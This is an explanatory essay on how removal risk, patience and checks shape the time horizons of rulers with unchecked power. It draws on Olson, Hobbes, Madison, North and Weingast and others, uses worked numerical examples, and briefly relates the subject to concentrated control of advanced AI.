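# Time horizons of people with unchecked power, and the risks of concentrated control

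## What a ruler's time horizon is and what counts as unchecked power

A ruler's time horizon is how far into the future consequences still affect his decisions. Economists, historians and political theorists study it because rulers' decisions about taxes, wars, schools and debt have effects decades later, often on people who had no say in them. Time horizons matter most when nobody can overrule the ruler. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the subject because a person or small group controlling very capable AI systems might need far less cooperation from others than past rulers did.

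One fear about people with unchecked power is that they will loot. A ruler who may soon be gone has little reason to look after what he will not own, so he takes what he can. *Corruption and the Curse* (Sarr and Swanson, 2013) presents an economic model of this choice. The unchecked ruler of a resource-rich country can invest at home and live off the proceeds, at the risk that someone ousts him, or he can turn the resources into cash and leave.

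The other fear is that a ruler with a distant goal will treat people now alive as a means to it. If nobody can stop him, he can continue even after the plan has started to fail. The standard example is Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, which ended in famine.

A longer horizon should reduce the first fear, but it may well increase the second. Asking whether a ruler is short-sighted is therefore not enough. The question is also ambiguous, because "short-term" and "long-term" can each mean several different things.

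### Patience, danger, welfare and nerve

Patience is the simplest of these. Economists call its opposite time preference, which means valuing a benefit less because it comes later. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a review of research on choices over time, distinguish this from the broader tendency to care less about later results for any reason, such as doubt that they will happen.

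A ruler's main doubt about the future is whether he will still be in power. His removal risk is the yearly chance that he loses power through overthrow, defeat, death or law. Danger can make a patient man behave like an impatient one, as the Scottish economist John Rae saw in 1834. In a passage that Frederick and colleagues quote, he called sailors and soldiers "prodigals" and observed that people who spent lavishly in the West Indies or New Orleans lived economically once they moved to healthier parts of Europe. Presumably their characters were the same, and they spent less because they were more likely to live to enjoy their savings.

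Researchers can sometimes separate impatience from other causes of short-sighted behaviour. In a public opinion experiment reported in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that people valued policy benefits less when they came later. Much of this came from uncertainty about whether the policy would work and whether politicians would stick to it, and there was little evidence of plain impatience. The subjects were ordinary citizens, so the results don't show how dictators think, but they are a good reason not to infer impatience from short-sighted behaviour alone.

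Whose welfare the ruler counts also matters. A ruler can plan fifty years ahead and care only about his own glory. Olson (1993) argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that palaces are a minor part of the burden autocrats place on their subjects, and that most of it comes from their appetites for military power, international prestige and more territory. Those are often long-term projects. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, had a secure throne at home while his agents plundered the Congo.

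People easily confuse an appetite for risk with a short time horizon. A ruler who risks his country in a war may enjoy taking risks, or he may be a cautious man who expects a coup. *The Politics of Diversion*, a statistical study of leaders' decisions to use force, found that leaders with short horizons behave more aggressively abroad, but only where they risk losing office unconstitutionally. Fear of being violently removed might produce that pattern, but it is less clear that temperament alone would.

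### A formula for the selfish ruler

Patience and removal risk are easy to combine for a ruler who values only what happens while he rules. In the standard economic model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, each year of delay multiplies the weight of a benefit by the same fraction, b, which measures the ruler's yearly patience. A benefit t years away therefore has a weight of b^t. If b is 0.97, the ruler discounts a benefit by 3% for each year he has to wait.

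Now suppose his removal risk is h, the same every year. He gets through one year with probability 1−h and through t years with probability (1−h)^t. A benefit that arrives after his fall is worth nothing to him, so he multiplies the two:

weight of a benefit t years away = (b(1−h))^t

Take two rulers who are equally patient, with b = 0.97, and offer each a benefit of 100 in twenty years' time.

| | Secure ruler (h = 2%) | Insecure ruler (h = 15%) |
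|---|---|---|
| Chance of still ruling after 20 years | 67% | 4% |
| Present worth of the benefit of 100 | about 36 | about 2 |
| Delay that halves a benefit's weight | about 14 years | under 4 years |
| Expected time in office | 50 years | under 7 years |

The last row follows from an argument in CORE Econ's *Leibniz 22.2.1*, a mathematical supplement to an economics textbook. If the yearly risk h never changes, a dictator who survives this year faces the same prospects next year. His expected time in office, D, is therefore one year plus a 1−h chance of another D years. This gives D = 1 + (1−h)D, so D = 1/h.

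With no removal risk, either man would value the benefit at 54. Removal risk can outweigh patience. A perfectly patient ruler (b = 1) who faces a 15% removal risk values the benefit at about 4, while a much less patient one (b = 0.90) who faces a 2% risk values it at about 8.

A ruler with b = 0.84 and h = 2% weighs the future almost exactly as a ruler with b = 0.97 and h = 15% does. An outside observer therefore can't tell from their choices alone which one is impatient and which one fears losing power. The difference matters a good deal because making their power more secure would lengthen the second ruler's time horizon but barely change the first's.

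The formula is crude because it treats both the discount rate and the risk of removal as constant. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, argue that political scientists have mostly borrowed the constant-rate model without asking how leaders actually weigh the present against the future. Frederick and colleagues report that researchers have tested virtually every assumption behind the model and found each one false in at least some situations, and that estimates of people's discount rates vary enormously between studies. A ruler's risk of removal rises with age and may fall after a successful purge, and his decisions depend on the risk he believes he faces.

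He can also spend money to lower it. *To invest or insure?*, a study of foreign aid to dictatorships, argues that dictators with short horizons forgo investment, spend on repression and private pay-offs to their opponents, and have a strong incentive to secure personal wealth. On this account, some of what looks like greed is insurance. These complications matter little to the contrast between 36 and 2, which is too wide for modest errors in b or h to close, but they would make a contrast between 36 and 30 unreliable.

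### Rulers who care about what comes after them

Few rulers are quite as selfish as that. Let w be the share of a benefit's value that survives, in the ruler's eyes, if it arrives after he has gone: 0 if he does not care, 1 if he cares just as much as when he is in power. The weight becomes

b^t × [(1−h)^t + w(1−(1−h)^t)]

At w = 0 this is the earlier formula. At w = 1 the removal risk drops out, and both rulers value the benefit at 54. At w = 0.5, where the ruler has partial concern for posterity, each valuation rises halfway from its w = 0 level to 54. The secure ruler's rises from 36 to 45, and the insecure ruler's from 2 to 28. The insecure ruler's rises much more because the removal risk had lowered it much more.

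It also makes him discount early years of delay more steeply than later ones. The insecure ruler with w = 0.5 takes about 10% off a benefit for the first year of delay, but only about 3% for each extra year after several decades. *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation* (Aguiar and Amador, 2011) gets a similar result from a model of economic growth under political friction. Incumbents in the model discount the near future too heavily, but this extra impatience disappears far ahead. Such a government might build up capital slowly for years and still, under some conditions, end up with as much as a better one.

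A ruler's time horizon also depends on what he cares about. Olson argues that a king who wants his heirs to succeed him plans further ahead, which is good for his subjects. But a coup that removes the king usually removes his family too, so having heirs gives him reason to plan beyond his death and much less reason to plan beyond a coup. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, point out that when a dictator falls, elected leaders may replace his group, someone from inside the group may replace him and continue the regime, or a rival group may set up a new autocracy. A ruler loyal to his party has more reason than the king to plan beyond his own fall, because the second outcome preserves the regime. A ruler who cares about the nation might accept any of the three outcomes, provided that the new leaders maintain the dams and the schools.

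When a ruler serves a doctrine, his work is lost if a successor abandons it, however well the country does. He therefore has a motive to bind his successors and to aim for lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard for anyone to change.

The same arithmetic supports the second fear. Suppose a project promises a benefit of 1 every year for ever, starting now. The selfish, insecure ruler values this at under 6, the selfish, secure one at about 20, and a ruler with w = 1 at about 33. If that last ruler is also perfectly patient, the sum has no limit. Any finite sacrifice now, however terrible, then looks worthwhile to him, as long as he is sure that the benefit will come and last.

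Some such rulers may have forgotten the living, but even one who counted every living subject in full would find them outweighed by an unlimited sum. Doubt about the project would restrain him. A 3% chance each year that it collapses would reduce the total to about 33, just as the same risk of removal would. If he had no doubts, the restraint would have to come from someone else who did and who was able to refuse him.

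### Checks, and how much power is unchecked

A check is any person, body or rule that can block, reverse or punish a decision. A legislature can block a war by refusing to fund it, a court can reverse a decree by annulling it, and a party can punish its leader by expelling him. Unchecked power is the power to make decisions that no other person or body can block, reverse or punish. Olson's definition of autocracy describes the pure case, in which the autocrat can overrule every judge and every other source of power in the society. This is also a disadvantage for the autocrat, because no court can hold him to his promises and his subjects therefore have reason to doubt them.

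Probably no ruler has ever had completely unchecked power, because soldiers can refuse to shoot. Unchecked power is a matter of degree, and the degree varies with the kind of decision. A ruler may be able to jail anyone he likes but unable to make a foreign bank lend to him.

Checks on a ruler are different from the risk that he will be removed, though the two are easy to confuse because the threat of a coup is a kind of check. It is a poor check because a coup punishes the ruler without correcting his decision, and the threat of one raises h, which shortens his time horizon. A court that strikes down a bad decree corrects the decision without changing his horizon. A president in his last lawful term has a short horizon because he knows he will soon leave office, yet he may face many checks.

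Political scientists sort dictatorships partly by whether anyone can restrain the leader. In a personalist autocracy, one person or a small circle holds power, and no party, army or legislature can restrain them. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) gives Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko as an example. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, a military command or a legislature binds the leader to some degree, as in Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party.

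How concentrated power is in a regime is separate from how harsh or closed the regime is. Blattman and colleagues count the Soviet Union after Stalin as a full autocracy that was relatively institutionalised, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez as a partly democratic system with highly concentrated rule. Concentration can also change within a country, as it did when Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping dismantled checks that had bound their offices.

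The degree of personalism is hard to measure. The paper compares six measures. One is based on how many posts the ruler holds and whether his relatives hold office, another on his ties to the security forces, and another on how many branches of government can veto a change of policy. Among autocracies, the correlations between the six run from 0.12 to 0.46, mostly around 0.2, so they do not all capture the same thing. By comparison, eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy at all correlate at 0.73 or more. The six even differ on whether Mao's rule was personalist. Any statistical claim about "personalist" rulers therefore depends heavily on which measure the researcher used.

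### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can run an experiment to settle which fear is right, so the evidence varies in quality. Philosophers and constitution writers often knew rulers at first hand and are good at spotting mechanisms, but they chose examples that suited their arguments. Economists can use models to work out exactly what follows if a ruler wants, say, as much revenue as possible, but not to find out how many rulers want revenue and how many want an empire.

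In laboratory experiments, researchers can assign power at random, so if the people given power then behave differently from the others, power is the likely cause. But power in a laboratory is slight and brief, and participants can't use it to cause harm on the scale of a famine.

Statistics on real rulers involve real stakes, but the rulers were not assigned at random, and a slump may both bring a strongman to power and hold back growth afterwards. Blattman and colleagues urge caution about causal claims from this kind of data. Their own method adjusts for each country's recent income, but a causal reading still assumes that other economic shocks are unrelated to the type of regime. Even a solid finding that personalist regimes do worse would not explain why. Blattman and colleagues list several possible reasons, including short horizons, a narrow base of support and the dictator's dilemma,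 which is that the more people fear a ruler, the less truth they tell him.

Case histories can help, since letters and minutes sometimes record what a ruler wanted and who warned him. But they are a skewed sample, because historians write more about catastrophes than about competent autocrats with uneventful reigns.

The evidence on advanced AI consists of arguments and records of who controls the companies and who can overrule them. There is no record of anyone ruling through an obedient AI, a system that reliably does whatever its controller wants. In a 2026 online debate about how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few, Seth Herd objects that history covers only people with far less power than that. He may be right. If so, the formula's h could fall close to zero for the first time, and evidence from rulers who had to fear their own guards would only partly apply.

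## Philosophers and constitution writers on which rulers take the long view

The idea that a secure ruler will look after his country is much older than the formula for it. Thomas Hobbes (1651) gave the best-known version in *Leviathan*, two years after the execution of Charles I. He wrote that anyone who holds power for the public also has private interests, and will usually put them first when the two conflict. Hobbes therefore thought power should go to a monarch, whose private interests matched the public's. A king gets his riches, power and honour only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects, so he can't prosper if they are poor and divided. But a corrupt member of an assembly may profit more from treacherous advice or a civil war than from general prosperity.

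Hobbes also thought that kings were steadier than assemblies. A king may change his mind like anyone else, but an assembly can reverse yesterday's decision because a few members stayed at home today. A king can also consult experts in private, well before he has to act. Hobbes admitted that flatterers may mislead a king, but argued that orators mislead assemblies just as easily.

The libertarian economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe restated the argument in terms of property in *Political Economy of Monarchy and Democracy*. Hoppe argues that a hereditary monarch owns the government, because he can leave it to his heir or even sell it. If he ruins the country, he lowers the value of his own estate. An elected politician is a caretaker who can use the government for a few years and loses nothing if its value falls after he leaves, so Hoppe expects him to use up whatever he can.

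Suppose the state owns a forest that yields timber worth 5 a year forever, or 60 if the ruler cuts it all down now. A king who discounts by 3% a year, and who cares as much about his heirs' income as about his own, values the standing forest at about 167 and keeps it. A selfish politician with the same discount rate, who is certain to leave after four years, values it at about 19 and cuts it down.

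### What the argument takes for granted

This only works if the king expects his family to keep the forest. If there is a 15% chance each year that a usurper will take it, the standing forest is worth about 28 to him, so he fells it too. In *Monarchy as private property government*, Slenzok notes that Hoppe seems to regard his conclusions as a simple application of economic theory to politics. But the theory predicts that owners will take the long view when their ownership is secure, and many kings were not secure.

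When James I, the first Stuart king of England, took the throne in 1603, crown lands brought in about half of royal revenue. According to North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), he and his son Charles I covered yearly shortfalls by selling all the land Elizabeth I had left them. Each sale reduced future income and so made the next shortfall worse. Although they were hereditary owners, they used up their capital much as Hoppe expects a caretaker to.

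Hobbes admitted that succession causes more difficulty in a monarchy than in other forms of government. He proposed letting the reigning king name his heir. But a named heir gains from the king's early death, and a king who realises this may prefer not to name one.

The heir may also be a child or a fool. Hobbes answered that a regent can govern for him, and he blamed any fighting over the regency on the ambition of subjects. This is a strange defence, since his case for monarchy began from the fact that people put their private interests first. More than a century earlier, Niccolò Machiavelli had observed in the *Discourses*, his commentary on Roman history, that the emperors who inherited power were all bad except Titus, while those who came to power by adoption were good. The succession of good emperors ended when Marcus Aurelius left the empire to his own son, Commodus.

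Hobbes and Hoppe also assume that the king wants wealth and can get it only from prosperous subjects. But Hobbes included honour among a king's aims, and he said a king should want strong subjects partly so that they could fight his enemies. A king who wants conquests has reason both to keep his people strong and to send them to die in war. Machiavelli thought that when an able tyrant extends his territory, the gains go to him and not to his city. And a ruler who owns mines or oil fields, like the one in Sarr and Swanson's model, can be rich while his subjects are poor.

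Hoppe also cites figures on government spending and debt. Spending rarely exceeded 15% of GDP before the First World War and had generally reached 50% by the mid-1970s. Britain's debt fell from £900 million in 1815 to under £700 million in 1914, then rose to more than £190 billion by 1987. But the debt figures aren't adjusted for inflation or economic growth. Relative to national income, British debt fell steeply between the late 1940s and the mid-1970s, when all adults could vote. Britain before 1914 is also an odd example of a thrifty monarchy, because Hoppe himself describes it as the one major European monarchy in which an elected parliament held supreme power.

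Investors in nineteenth-century British government bonds don't seem to have shared Hoppe's view of democracy. Dasgupta and Ziblatt found that the premium these investors demanded dropped sharply as voting reform advanced and passed. Hoppe does not want kings back. He thinks they also exploit their subjects, but less than democratic governments do.

### Princes and peoples under law

Hobbes wanted a sovereign nobody could stop, because he thought that dividing power led to civil war. Machiavelli was more worried about such a ruler. In a chapter titled *That a people is wiser and more constant than a prince*, he argued that the historians who called the multitude fickle were comparing lawless crowds with princes who obeyed laws. He thought that a people living under laws was at least as steady and prudent as a prince living under them, and that a lawless prince was worse than a lawless people.

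Machiavelli also thought that people who hear two equally gifted speakers on opposite sides nearly always choose the better policy. He warned in an earlier chapter of the *Discourses* that a false appearance of advantage often leads them to desire their own ruin. But he wrote that a good man can talk an unruly people out of a mistake, while nobody can talk to a bad prince, and the only remedy is steel. Even if peoples and princes made equally bad plans, the people's would be much easier to stop.

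Montesquieu, the French judge whose work influenced the American founders, also cared more about whether rulers obeyed laws than about how many rulers there were. He defined monarchy as one person governing by fixed laws, and despotism as one person governing by will and caprice. Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* explains that nothing can check a despot. Montesquieu compared despots to people who cut down a tree to get its fruit. Their subjects become short-sighted too, because nobody repairs a house or plants trees when the ruler may take them tomorrow. Montesquieu's remedy, in Book XI of *On the Spirit of the Laws* (1748), was to arrange government so that power checks power, since experience showed that anyone who has power tends to abuse it.

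### Senators, presidents and voters

James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51, one of the 1787–88 essays defending the proposed American constitution, that written limits on power were not enough. He thought officials in each branch also needed the means and the motive to resist the other branches, so the constitution should tie their ambition to the powers of their office. This makes it harder for one branch to seize power, but officials in different branches may still all think only of the next election.

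Madison looked to the Senate for foresight. In Federalist 62 and 63, he wrote that some measures work at once, while others work only as part of a long series. A house elected every two years can supply only one or two steps in such a series, so it would be unfair to hold it responsible for the final result. He compared it to a tenant who takes land for one year and can't answer for improvements that need six. The tenant resembles the caretaker Hoppe described two centuries later, but Madison proposed longer terms instead of ownership. Senators would serve for six years, and only a third of the seats would come up for election at a time.

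Madison also wanted the Senate to be slow, because people in a passion may demand what they will later regret. The Athenians, he said, sentenced citizens to hemlock one day and voted them statues the next. His evidence for the benefits of a senate was thin, though. His only examples were Sparta, Rome and Carthage, and he was campaigning for ratification of the Constitution.

A senate that takes the long view may also serve the long-term interests of the wrong people. In 1846 and again in 1847, the House of Representatives voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico. Slaveholders were thinking about the long-term future of slavery and opposed the ban, and the Senate, where slave states held just over half the seats, never passed it.

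Alexander Hamilton applied similar reasoning to presidents in Federalist No. 72, where he opposed any rule barring them from re-election. He argued that a greedy man who knew when he had to leave would take what he could before then, and an ambitious one might try to stay by force. Even a man who loved fame would avoid long and difficult projects if he had to leave them to a successor who might be incompetent or hostile. Researchers have since tested this prediction on politicians in their last permitted term.

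Hamilton still wanted voters to be able to dismiss a president. In the formula, h, the yearly risk of removal, does not depend on how well a ruler governs. If a ruler can lower that risk by governing well, it may improve his conduct instead of making him grab what he can. But pleasing voters by next November is different from governing well for thirty years.

Hamilton conceded part of Hobbes's argument. In Federalist No. 75, he wrote that a hereditary king has too much at stake in his country for foreigners to bribe him easily, whereas a president of modest means might take the money. His solution was to have the president share the treaty power with the Senate. He may have overestimated how hard kings were to bribe, since Charles II of England had taken secret payments from Louis XIV.

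Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831–32, doubted that democracies had much foresight. In *Democracy in America* (1835 and 1840), he wrote that they find it hard to stick to a plan, especially in foreign affairs, or to put up with discomfort now for a benefit later. He compared an aristocracy to a firm and enlightened man who never dies. He also feared that private citizens would stop thinking about the distant future as religious belief weakened and fortunes rose and fell more quickly.

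But Tocqueville thought the Americans had a great advantage in being able to repair their mistakes. A government that plans poorly for the future but can reverse its decisions may well do less harm than one that plans far ahead but can't reverse them.

### Promises that a ruler cannot break

Checks can also help the ruler himself. As Olson noted, an autocrat has trouble making a credible commitment, which is a promise that people believe because its maker could not easily break it. He may sincerely intend to repay a loan, then decide during a war to keep the money.

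Suppose the secure and insecure rulers from the earlier table each owe 110 and will lose all future credit if they default. That credit is worth 10 a year to each of them from next year on. The secure ruler, whose removal risk is 2%, values his future credit at about 192, so he repays. The insecure ruler, whose risk is 15%, values his at about 47, so he defaults. Lenders who foresee this will refuse to lend to him, or charge so much interest that he has even more reason to default.

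North and Weingast think reputation alone so often failed to keep early modern kings honest because frequent and increasingly expensive wars put the kings' survival at risk. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They then got no interest for several years, and the Crown did not repay them until 1628. The courts were little help to lenders because the king could dismiss judges for ruling against him.

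Parliament tried to restrain the Stuarts by refusing them money unless they accepted limits on their power. At first this made things worse, because a king short of money looked harder for other things to seize. A partial check like this can shorten a ruler's time horizon, because it makes him more desperate but leaves him free to plunder.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary, Parliament required the Crown to get its consent before raising new taxes or changing the terms of a loan. Parliament could also audit spending, and judges kept their posts as long as they behaved properly. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest. Lenders to the government founded the Bank of England in 1694, and the Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. In return for these limits, Parliament gave the king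 enough revenue to govern, and William could fight France.

A king who broke the settlement risked losing his throne, as James II had. That threat did not have to shorten his time horizon, because he could avoid it by keeping his word.

North and Weingast list these long-term government loans:

| Date | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,000,000 | 14% |
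| March 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| April 1697 | £1,400,000 | 6.3% |
| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |
| June 1739 | £300,000 | 3% |

Yearly interest of £140,000 covers a loan of £1 million at the first rate, 14%, and one of about £4.7 million at the last, 3%. Total government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. A borrower who wants much more money usually has to pay a higher rate, so North and Weingast infer from the falling rates that lenders had come to trust the government.

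### Whether the vetoes did it

The timing fits this account poorly. The new rules were already several years old in 1693, when the government paid 14% interest. Holland had been borrowing at 4% around the time of the revolution. If default risk alone explained the gap, lenders in 1693 still thought there was about a 9% chance each year of losing everything. North and Weingast can reply that trust takes time to build, but Parliament also voted more taxes, among other changes, and a borrower with more income is safer to lend to regardless of who can overrule him.

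Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of war and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. The evidence for a wider economic effect is even weaker. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, cites a 1996 study by Gregory Clark, which found that the revolution had no significant effect on the real return to capital. The huge increase in lending is therefore better evidence for North and Weingast's argument than the fall in rates, though it can't separate the effect of the vetoes from that of the new taxes.

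Stasavage (2002) makes a different criticism in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, about who held the vetoes. He accepts that vetoes help on average but argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient. Most members of both houses of Parliament were landowners, and a default would have let them cut the taxes on their own land. He thinks party politics stopped them. London's moneyed men made up only 10–15% of the Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowners supported them on debt in return for their support on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession.

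If he is right, lenders should have worried whenever the Whigs lost power, even though every veto was still in place. In 1710 Queen Anne replaced her Whig ministers with Tories, who then won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England shares fell by 20% between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without giving the creditors a choice. (North and Weingast's list of loans has no entries between 1707 and 1721.) Rates fell again when the Whigs returned in 1715, although the war had also ended by then. Using loans from 1690–1730, Stasavage estimates that rates were about two percentage points higher under full Tory control than under full Whig control, but he had few loans to work with.

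His French example dates from 1715, when Louis XIV died during a fiscal crisis. The duc de Saint-Simon proposed calling the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met for a century, so that it would default on the crown's debts. Most of the deputies would come from the provinces, while the king's creditors were financiers in Paris, so Saint-Simon expected the assembly to prefer bankruptcy to new taxes and to spare the Regent the blame. In the end the Regent defaulted without calling the assembly.

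Someone with a veto will protect the future only if he has a stake in it. This applies to a board that can overrule the head of an AI company, as it did to Parliament. The English settlement made the government take a longer view when dealing with its creditors, who had such a stake. But under William the government spent the money it borrowed on a war, and the settlement offered much less to people who had neither votes nor bonds.

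### Delay and deadlock

Anyone who can block a bad decision can usually block a good one too. Montesquieu recognised that powers which check each other might stop acting altogether, but he trusted events to force them to move together. Hamilton was less confident. In *Federalist* 22 he complained that a few absent states could bring Congress to a halt under the Articles of Confederation, and he compared it to the Polish parliament, where a single vote could stop everything. He thought such rules led to delay, intrigue and contemptible compromises. A slow government will probably avoid some reckless projects, but it may also respond too late to a growing danger.

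Deadlock can even lead a government to break a promise that nobody decided to break. Suppose revenue falls and the government must raise taxes or cut spending to pay its creditors. Stasavage points out that a single body with a veto can then cause a default by refusing both. More vetoes would make this more likely. The Bank of England reduced the danger because government revenue increasingly passed through it. If the government stopped paying its debts, the Bank could cut off its money, so a deadlock would hurt ministers as well as creditors.

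## Economic models of self-interested rulers

The economist Mancur Olson traced his theory of dictatorship to a remark by a villager in southern Italy, who said monarchy was the best government because the king owned the country, and an owner fixes bad wiring. Hoppe later built a theory on much the same idea. Olson, a committed democrat, agreed that an owner has reason to maintain his property, but thought the comparison with a landlord failed when it came to rent. A landlord owns one house among many, so competition limits what he can charge. An autocrat is in the position of someone who owns all the wealth in the country, including people's capacity to work, so he has reason both to keep it in good repair and to charge a monopolist's price for it.

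### From roving to stationary bandits

Olson's argument begins with anarchy. Bands of robbers roam the country, and each band takes everything it finds, because the next band will take whatever it leaves. Farmers then have little reason to grow anything robbers might want, so there is soon little to steal.

Now suppose one leader seizes a territory, drives the other bands out and robs the same people every year. If he leaves them enough to make work worthwhile, he can collect more next year. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but also fought bandits, including the army of a robber known as White Wolf. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson thought governments of large societies normally began this way rather than by agreement, because in a population of a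 million, someone who helps establish order bears the full burden of his effort but gets only about a millionth of the benefit.

To find the tax rate that suits the bandit best, suppose the country would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax discourages enough work to reduce output by 1.

| Tax rate | National income | Autocrat's revenue | Total income of a ruling group that also earns a third of after-tax income |
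|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 20.8 |

The autocrat chooses a 50% tax rate because a higher rate would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. His subjects are still better off than under anarchy.

The tax rate also determines how much the autocrat spends on public goods such as roads and courts. At 50%, he gets half of any increase in national income. If a bridge costs 10 and raises income by 30, he collects 15 and builds it. If it raises income by only 15, he collects 7.5 and doesn't build it, although the country would gain. Olson's general rule is that the autocrat keeps spending until the last unit spent raises national income by one divided by his share, which here is 2. Spending on basic order easily raises income by more than that, because income would be so low without it.

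The last column of the table shows why Olson expected a democratic majority to take less. Its members earn wages and profits as well as controlling taxes, so they lose both income and tax revenue when the economy shrinks. In the example, a group with a third of market income does best at a tax rate of 25%, and a group with half or more would take nothing for itself.

The blog post *An Olsonian puzzle* objects that more democratic countries have larger public sectors. From data on 162 countries, it estimates that a fully democratic government in a country of average wealth would spend about 37.5% of GDP, and a fully autocratic one about 24.5%. This is only a limited problem for Olson's theory, because much public spending pays for services that voters want, and his claim concerns what rulers take for themselves. He also expected some democracies to redistribute a great deal, because a lobby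 that represents 1% of the economy bears only 1% of the damage it does.

McGuire and Olson (1998) develop Olson's verbal argument mathematically in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, points out that labour is the only input in their model and that the ruler's restraint depends on taxes discouraging work. If people worked just as hard whatever the tax, he would take everything, though he would also provide the best possible level of public goods, since all the gains would be his. A ruler who doesn't need willing workers therefore has no reason to limit taxes to encourage work.

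### Why a short reign makes him confiscate

The ruler in the table did not have to look ahead, because people responded to his taxes within the year. The future matters more for mills, ships and orchards, which yield tax revenue for decades. Olson's rule is that a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect from it while in power.

Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax, with the first payment due now. Under the weighting formula used earlier, the payments are worth 5/(1−b(1−h)) in total. With patience b at 0.97, this comes to about 101 for the secure ruler, whose removal risk h is 2%, and about 28 for the insecure one, whose risk is 15%. Since seizing the mill yields 100, the secure ruler taxes it, while the insecure ruler seizes it.

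The secure ruler's decision is close, though. If the first payment comes in a year, the stream is worth only 96 to him and he seizes the mill too. Even if the first payment comes now, he seizes it once his removal risk rises above about 2.1%, which corresponds to an expected reign of about 49 years. Very few rulers can expect to last that long, so on these figures nearly all would confiscate nearly everything.

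One reason they don't is that other owners may respond to a seizure by investing less. If that costs the ruler another 3 a year in tax, leaving the mill alone is worth about 162 to the secure ruler, well above the gain from seizing it. It is worth about 46 to the insecure ruler, who still seizes it.

An autocrat who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing property, defaulting on his debts, printing money and ignoring long-term contracts. Olson adds that a ruler may be sure of keeping power somewhere but unsure of keeping a particular province. During a war over borders, he may treat that province as a roving bandit would.

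Subjects know all this, so they invest less even under a secure ruler, since he may fall ill or a desperate successor may replace him. Robinson mentions a related problem. Once a farmer has planted an orchard, the trees will bear fruit at almost any tax rate, so the ruler wants a higher rate than the one that persuaded the farmer to plant. A farmer who foresees this doesn't plant the orchard.

An autocracy can't easily solve the problem of succession. Any body strong enough to install the next ruler would also be strong enough to restrain or remove the present one, in which case he would not be an autocrat. Olson concluded that autocracies rarely do well economically for more than a generation. He acknowledged that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than autocrats, and that democracies lose a good deal of efficiency as a result. But in a secure democracy, courts enforce property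 rights and contracts whoever is in office, so people can set up trusts for their great-grandchildren even when the president is focused on the next election.

### When growth endangers the ruler

Olson assumes that a ruler's policies don't affect his risk of being removed. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, notes that Olson therefore can't explain dictators who last for decades while their economies fail. Robinson explains these cases by arguing that development can itself threaten a ruler. For example, roads that carry goods to market also help rebels reach the capital.

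Suppose a ruler collects 20 a year. Spending 10 on road repairs this year would bring him 13 in extra tax, a profit of 3. But better roads also make it easier for his opponents to organise, which raises his chance of losing power this year by two percentage points. The secure ruler, who spared the mill, values his future years in office at about 393. The extra risk costs him about 8, more than the profit, so he lets the roads decay. The insecure ruler, who seized the mill, values his future years at about 111. The same risk costs him only about 2, so he repairs the roads.

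Impatience has the same effect. A ruler with a 2% removal risk who discounts the future by 20% a year would value his remaining time in office at about 74. He would expect to lose only 1.5 from the extra danger, so he would repair the roads. In Robinson's model, too, once power is valuable enough for others to want to take it, a ruling group that values the future more chooses worse policy.

The same comparison implies that oil and minerals make a ruler more likely to neglect roads, because they make office more valuable without making roads more useful. An educated workforce makes neglect less likely, because it does more with good roads. Owning a larger share of the economy gives the ruler more of the benefit from growth, as Olson says, but also more to lose. The opposition might promise to leave him in office, or to compensate him afterwards, if he built the roads, but nobody could hold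 them to that promise.

Robinson's historical examples fit the mechanism well. Haiti's road network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 by 1969 under François Duvalier. Rafael Trujillo controlled about 85% of the Dominican Republic's economy, which should have made him an ideal stationary bandit, yet he avoided building roads that would connect villages to the modern economy. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway, while Russia had 501 km and the Habsburg Empire 1,357 km. Historians Robinson cites say the Russian and Habsburg governments feared that railways would help revolutionaries.

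But Robinson chose these cases himself, and it is hard to know how safe the rulers felt. He concedes that a long reign could be due to luck, though he reads the histories as showing that the Duvaliers and the Somozas of Nicaragua felt secure for many years. His claim that the dictators who made East Asia rich had no dynastic ambitions is less convincing, because Chiang Kai-shek's son went on to rule Taiwan.

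The model also omits an important effect of patience because its public investments last only one year. In a version Robinson sketches with more durable investments, a more patient ruler values their future benefits more but is also more anxious to stay in office, so the net effect of patience could go either way.

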